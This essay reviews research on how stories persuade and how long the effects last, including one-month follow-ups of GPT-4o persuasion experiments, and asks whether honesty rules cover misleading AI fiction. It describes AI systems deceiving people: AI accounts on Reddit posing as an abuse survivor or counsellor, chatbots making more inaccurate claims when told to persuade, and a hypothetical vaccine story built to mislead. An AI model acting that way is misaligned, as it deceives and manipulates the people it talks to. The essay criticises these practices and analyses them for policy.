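General theories of persuasion, such as the elaboration likelihood model, predict that a story's effect will fade. These theories hold that a new attitude lasts when people think the message through, because they then form other beliefs that support it, and that absorbed readers do little of this thinking. Transportation theorists, who study stories specifically, expect the effect to last or even grow, because an absorbing story leaves vivid memories.

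*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested these predictions with 81 people in Cologne. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a hoax staged by his parents and friends. The story's characters make 16 factual claims, half of them false (for example, that exercise weakens the heart and lungs). The other 23 participants read an unrelated story. About half of all participants rated their agreement with the claims right after reading, and the rest two weeks later.

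The false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on a 9-point scale among people who answered straight after reading, and by 0.61 points among those who answered two weeks later. These shifts equal about 4 and 8 points on a 100-point scale. True claims had no significant effect at either time.

Psychologists call this kind of growth a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter propose that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction, but later remember the claim and forget where they read it, so they stop discounting it. An AI label might lose its force in the same way. A reader who distrusts Dan's story because ChatGPT wrote it may remember the story a month later but forget who wrote it. Appel and Richter did not test their explanation, but they suggest doing so by reminding some readers of the source before they answer. If forgetting the source causes the growth,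 the reminder should prevent it.

The growth is uncertain. Appel and Richter's test compared true claims with false ones, and the gap between them widened significantly over the two weeks. But part of the widening came from a small rise in agreement after true claims. For the false claims alone, the published averages and standard errors imply growth of 0.27 points, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero.

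The experiment also had no argument condition, so it can't show that the effects of stories last longer than those of arguments. The claims it tested were passing remarks with little connection to the plot. A reader's support for the night bus after reading about Dan depends on what happens to him, so it may not change over time in the same way as belief in a half-remembered claim about exercise.

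### Has anyone repeated the result?

Later evidence is stronger for effects that last than for effects that grow. Appel and Mara (2013) cite the kidnapping experiment and two other studies as signs that fiction can still have a strong influence after two weeks, which is a more modest claim than that its influence increases. A 1994 experiment by Gibson and Zillmann, as described by Appel and Richter, gave an earlier hint of growth. People who read descriptions of individual car-jackings had a more distorted picture of the crime after a week than they had at first.

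The broadest test of this question is Oschatz and Marker's (2020) meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*. It combined 14 studies that compared one story with one non-narrative message and measured the effects both immediately and later. The delays ranged from a day to six months and averaged about two months.

| Outcome | Advantage of stories at once (d) | Advantage after a delay (d) |
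|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | 0.11 (−0.11 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Intentions | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.23) |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.28) |

Stories had an overall advantage of about 4 points on a 100-point scale both immediately and later, and the change between the two times was not significant. In the seven studies that used fiction, the advantage was 0.07 immediately and 0.08 later, so there is no sign of a general sleeper effect.

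A steady gap between stories and other messages implies that stories keep a larger share of their effect, unless neither kind of message fades. Oschatz and Marker conclude instead that the two fade together. Suppose a story moves people 8 points and an argument moves them 6. If both lose half their effect, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1. For the gap to stay at 2, the story could fall to 5 while the argument falls to 3. The data are too imprecise to show which of these happened, because the interval for the later advantage is wide enough to include half of the original one.

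Another of their analyses suggests that the advantage does shrink. The advantage for stories was smaller in studies with longer delays, by 0.002 for each extra day (p = 0.037). Oschatz and Marker treat this decline as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage. But the studies with longer delays may also have differed in other ways. Laboratory experiments found a larger delayed advantage than field experiments (0.36 compared with 0.11), and if the laboratory experiments also had shorter delays, that could produce the same pattern.

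All but two of the studies were about health, so the results may not carry over to politics. The set also includes Appel and Richter's experiment, even though its control group read another story rather than a non-narrative message. That comparison measures the whole effect of a story, which is normally larger than its advantage over an argument.

### A month after talking with GPT-4o

In the first *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month. The table includes only participants who answered both times and shows how far they differed from the control group.

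| What people received | Effect at once (points) | Effect after a month (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| 200-word message, first round | 6.05 (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |
| Conversation, second round | 8.99 (8.42 to 9.55) | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |

After a month, the conversation's lead over the message had almost disappeared. In a direct comparison, it fell by 2.84 points (interval 0.47 to 5.21), from 2.94 to 0.1. The remaining lead has a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way, so the conversation could still have had a modest advantage. But if the vote is a month away, a campaign has less reason to prefer a nine-minute conversation to a message that takes a minute to read.

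These figures don't show that attitudes formed by reading last longer. The conversation's initial effect was larger, so its lead would have shrunk to about 1 point even if both formats had kept 40% of their effects. The shares kept are also imprecise, and by a rough calculation could be anywhere from 24% to 48% for the first-round conversation and from 23% to 76% for the message.

These results also don't show how long the effects of stories last, because the conversations used all eight persuasion strategies and the researchers did not report each strategy's one-month effect separately. The ranking could change if the effects faded at even modestly different rates. Chatbots instructed to use information moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with about 8.3 for those instructed to use storytelling. If the information chatbots kept 36% of their effect, 3.8 points would remain, and the storytelling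 chatbots would need to keep 46% of theirs to match that.

The existing data could provide a first answer, because thousands of people came back a month later. But only about one conversation in eight used storytelling, so the estimate would be much less precise than those in the table.

### Prejudice after one week and five

The AI conversations about immigration had a more lasting effect. Costello and colleagues found that, five weeks later, people who had talked about immigration were still 2.56 points less prejudiced, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who had talked about smartphones. The p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 4.3 points. The initial effect was roughly 3 points, so most of it may have lasted, even though people were hearing many other messages about immigration during the 2024 US election. In summarizing their results, the researchers mention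 a lasting effect on prejudice but not on support for pro-immigration policies.

By contrast, Crabtree and colleagues found that the effects of their conversations about transgender rights had shrunk substantially after one week. When human canvassers talked with voters in Florida about the same subject, the effects lasted at least three months.

The stories may explain the difference in how long the effects lasted, but the experiments also differed in their topics and control groups. A story about an immigrant was the best predictor of change in the first experiment, while Crabtree and colleagues' chatbot concentrated on moral values, though it could tell stories too. Crabtree and colleagues' control group had no conversation. Some people who had just spent six exchanges with a chatbot that defended transgender rights may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and that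 part of the effect would soon disappear. Costello and colleagues also did not assign the stories at random.

### The missing comparison

To test this directly, researchers could have an AI write a story and an argument of the same length, with the same facts. Dan's story would have to mention the £6 and the one worker in five, perhaps on a notice at the bus stop. The researchers would randomly assign people to read the story, the argument or an unrelated text, then measure their attitudes straight away and again some weeks later.

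Researchers would also have to decide whether to question the same people twice. Hackenburg and colleagues did, which makes their estimates of how much the effects fade more precise. But people who have just written down their opinions may remember their answers and repeat them, which would make any message's effect seem to last longer. Appel and Richter avoided this by measuring beliefs in different people at each time, but that requires more participants. A compromise would be to question a random half of the participants only at the follow-up.

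The number of people a study needs depends on how differently stories and arguments fade. Suppose each moves attitudes 8 points at first. If they faded like the stories and statistics in Graeber and colleagues' experiments, 5.4 and 2.2 points would remain, and about 900 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. If the story kept 50% of its effect and the argument 36%, the difference would be only 1.1 points, and about 8,000 people in each group would have to return for the follow-up. Adjusting for earlier attitudes would roughly halve that number if earlier and later attitudes had a correlation of 0.7.

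Asking people what they remember would also help. Priya might recall Dan's walk home in detail but forget that the council was deciding whether to pay for a bus. The story's effect on her attitude might then have faded even though she still remembered the story.

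## Can an AI story mislead without stating anything false, and do honesty rules cover it?

An AI story can mislead people without stating anything false, because readers draw conclusions about the real world from what happens to the characters. Honesty rules for AI mostly concern what a system asserts, so they largely exempt fiction presented as fiction. Rules against manipulation cover some of these cases, but the main European rule applies only where significant harm is likely.

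### A story with nothing to check

Suppose a chatbot writes a story set in a small village. Four neighbours get a flu vaccine in October, and by Christmas all four are in bed with flu. A fifth, who wasn't vaccinated, stays well and brings them soup. No character blames the vaccine, and the narrator makes no claim about it. But a reader who takes the village as typical will conclude that the vaccine is useless or harmful.

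Now suppose that in reality 2% of vaccinated people and 10% of unvaccinated people catch flu in a winter (these figures are invented too). If each person's risk is independent, the chance that four vaccinated neighbours all catch it is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00000016,

or about one in six million. The story shows something that almost never happens, and nothing in it tells the reader so.

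True stories can mislead in the same way. If 2% of vaccinated people and 10% of unvaccinated people catch flu, a town with 8,000 vaccinated and 2,000 unvaccinated people would have 160 cases among the vaccinated and 200 among the unvaccinated. A campaigner could publish accurate accounts of all 160 vaccinated cases and never mention that the vaccine cuts the risk by four-fifths. Fiction makes this selection easier because the writer can invent the cases.

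### What readers learn from fiction

Readers pick up facts from stories, including wrong ones. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing correct and incorrect facts about the world, then a general knowledge test. Readers used both kinds of fact in their answers, and did so more often if they had read the stories repeatedly. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading also made them more likely to believe they had known the facts before the experiment, even for errors that people rarely made without having read them.

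Prior knowledge offers little protection. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that errors affected people's later answers just as much when they had already known the correct fact. The errors even affected answers to questions people had first answered correctly and with the highest confidence.

Warnings don't help much either. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on them just as much. Simplifying the stories, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. Students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated 5% of the errors they had caught, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

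Most of these errors were bits of trivia. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) used claims that matter more, such as whether seat belts save lives. In their first experiment, 28 students read a 19-page story in which the characters discussed 16 such topics, sometimes incorrectly. The students then judged whether statements were true "in everyday life". They made twice as many mistakes on topics the characters had got wrong, although other students at the same university had picked the correct version about 92% of the time without reading the story. In later experiments, students made far fewer mistakes when they had to correct the errors as they read, which few people do when reading a novel.

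In all these experiments, the story stated the error somewhere. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, tested something closer to the village story, where readers had to work out the conclusion for themselves. For example, a sailor might announce that she is going to cross the world's largest ocean, and several pages later her ship might be halfway across the Atlantic. Together, these details imply that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, though no sentence states it. Readers drew both true and false conclusions in this way, and later gave them as answers on a general knowledge test. It made no difference whether the two clues were next to each other or many sentences apart.

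The village story depends on a looser inference, from a few cases to a general rate. The closest evidence is the car-jacking experiment, in which people who read about individual cases had a distorted picture of the crime. None of the AI experiments has measured what rate readers infer from a story.

### Does it help to know that a story is fiction?

A story can persuade readers even when they know it is made up. Appel and Maleckar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested this with 186 people. Three groups read the same story, presented as non-fiction, as fiction or as a fake, meaning that the author had invented the events but claimed they were true. A fourth group read an unrelated story. Compared with that group, readers shifted towards the story's view under all three descriptions.

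The description still had some influence. The non-fiction version had a larger advantage over the fake among people who enjoy thinking hard, as one would expect if they were the ones who heeded the warning. Fiction also seemed to persuade better than a fake because readers became more absorbed in it, though the mediation analysis behind this can't establish the cause.

A fiction label may even make readers less critical. Green and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, gave 392 students a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. When the topic did not seem to affect them personally, students who don't usually enjoy thinking hard examined the speech more critically if they believed it was real. The factual label did not make the speech more persuasive. The result may not hold for stories, but it gives no reason to expect a fiction label to protect readers.

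There is some evidence that people can separate fact from fiction. *Amazing but true* reports results suggesting that readers rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they update their beliefs about the real world. In the research that Adornetti criticises, an episode of *The X-Files* did not increase belief in conspiracies. But people don't separate fact from fiction reliably enough for a fiction label to solve the problem. An AI label can make a story less absorbing, but readers can't tell from it whether the events are typical.

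### What fact-checking catches

Fact-checking works well on the most persuasive approach in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

The instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate:

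| Model | Accurate claims, information instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Inaccurate claims increased by more than these percentages suggest, because GPT-4o also made more claims overall. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include 9.5 inaccurate ones, while 10 claims at 78% accuracy include 2.2. So people who talked with the information version heard at least four times as many inaccurate claims.

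The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. They also found no added effect from inaccurate claims after accounting for the total number of claims. A persuader who sticks to the truth may therefore lose very little persuasiveness, and one who tells the village story doesn't need any false claims.

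A fact-checker will find no claims to check in that story, so its share of accurate claims is undefined. If the chatbot tells the story during an otherwise accurate conversation, the chatbot's accuracy score won't change.

To detect the harm, researchers have to measure readers' beliefs instead of the text. They could ask, "Out of 100 vaccinated people, how many will catch flu this winter?" If people who read an unrelated story say 5 on average and those who read the village story say 15, the village story has raised the average estimate by 10, when the true number is 2. Measuring beliefs also fits how *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines deception, as manipulating people by inducing false beliefs in them. By that definition, a message can deceive even if every sentence in it is true. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that most definitions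 also require an intention to deceive, but they leave this out because researchers disagree about whether a language model can have one.

### Invented lives presented as real

An openly fictional story can mislead readers about how common something is, and so can an invented experience that an AI presents as real. The second also contains a lie, because the AI claims that the events happened to somebody.

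In the best-known case, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters award a delta to comments that change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments from November 2024 to March 2025. In some, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Users found out only in April 2025, when the forum's moderators made the experiment public.

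The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI reply. The first was based on the post alone. The second also used another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics, based on their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers claimed that about 17% of the first kind, 18% of the second and 9% of the third earned a delta, compared with about 3% of comments by people.

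Even if those figures are accurate, they don't show that the false life stories persuaded anyone. The researchers varied what the AI knew about the poster, not whether it claimed a personal history, so well-made arguments could explain the whole result. The comparison with people wasn't randomized either. The draft was never peer reviewed, because the researchers dropped their plan to publish after the public reaction.

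The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that users had consented. An abuse survivor might have confided in an account whose own story of abuse was invented. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

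The immigrant stories in the AI canvassing experiment are harder to classify. The chatbot told people about an immigrant, without claiming to have lived through anything itself. That immigrant could have been a documented person, a composite of several real cases or an invention. A language model can easily invent someone who resembles thousands of real people, and unless it draws on a source, neither it nor the listener can check whether the person exists. The chatbot makes clear that the case is hypothetical if it begins "Imagine a woman who...", but it claims that she exists if it begins "There's a woman in Ohio who...".

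Scripted agents, such as the one Offer-Westort and colleagues built, can avoid this problem because people can trace each prewritten story to its source. But even a real case can be unrepresentative.

### How current rules treat fiction

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. The proposal focuses on statements because outsiders can check them more easily than a system's beliefs or intentions. An AI that claims to be a trauma counsellor clearly fails this standard, and one that vouches for an immigrant it made up probably does too. The village story passes because a sentence in an openly fictional story makes no claim about the real world.

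AI companies' own rules go further. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, counts deliberately withholding information as a form of lying, at least in the versions published in 2025. Those versions also bar the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis. They allow it to write political persuasion for a broad audience, but not content that aims to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. Neither Dan's story nor Meera's contains a lie, but under that rule Dan's would be acceptable as a leaflet for the whole town, while Meera's might not be, because a campaign built it around Priya's job and child.

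Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role play that a user requests doesn't count as lying. When Claude speaks for itself, however, it must not create false impressions through true statements or selective framing, or influence people by means that bypass their reasoning. Claude would break these rules if it told the village story to put a user off vaccination. If a campaigner asked Claude to write the story for other people to read, Claude would have to decide by weighing the likely harm rather than by the honesty rules.

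Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with no exception for fiction. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

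The night bus story could hardly meet those conditions. The village story might, if a reader refused a vaccine because of it and became seriously ill, but it would be difficult to prove that the story caused the refusal, because experiments measure average effects across groups. If 30 in every thousand readers refuse the vaccine, compared with 20 in every thousand people who haven't read the story, the story has changed about 10 decisions, but nobody can tell which 10 of the 30 refusals it caused.

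### Should honesty rules exempt fiction?

The case for exempting stories from honesty rules is that novelists don't lie when they invent things, and people who ask a chatbot for a story know it will be invented. Thrillers often depend on rare events such as plane crashes, and a detective series can have more murders in one village than the surrounding county has in a decade. A rule that required stories to match real rates would forbid most thrillers. *Memory of Fictional Information* points out that fiction lets people explore real ideas and social issues safely, and such a rule would limit that.

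The case against limiting honesty rules to assertions is that readers learn from fiction even when nobody asserts anything. They picked up false facts even after warnings, and the story in Appel and Maleckar's experiment still changed beliefs when readers knew it was a fake. If the rules cover only assertions, a persuader whose chatbot is not allowed to state that a vaccine is useless can have it write a story about four sick neighbours instead. Human propagandists can do this too, but a chatbot can write a new story for every reader in seconds.

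The exemption from honesty rules is right, because checking fiction for false statements would rule out a harmless novel in which a character gets the capital of Russia wrong. It would also allow the village story, which is objectionable because somebody chose its events to create a false belief and hid that purpose. This is close to what Jones and Bergen call manipulation, covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They warn that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion, for instance when someone selects facts to support a case. Selecting events for a plot raises the same difficulty.

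So an exemption for fiction is safe only if a separate rule covers manipulation, and current rules leave gaps. The companies' rules could cover the village story, but the companies write and enforce those rules themselves, and a campaign can use a model from a developer that has no such rules. Article 5 is law, but it doesn't cover a story that slightly shifts many people's beliefs without provable harm to any of them. Asking readers to estimate the real rate before and after a story would at least give regulators evidence of a false belief, which checking the text cannot provide.
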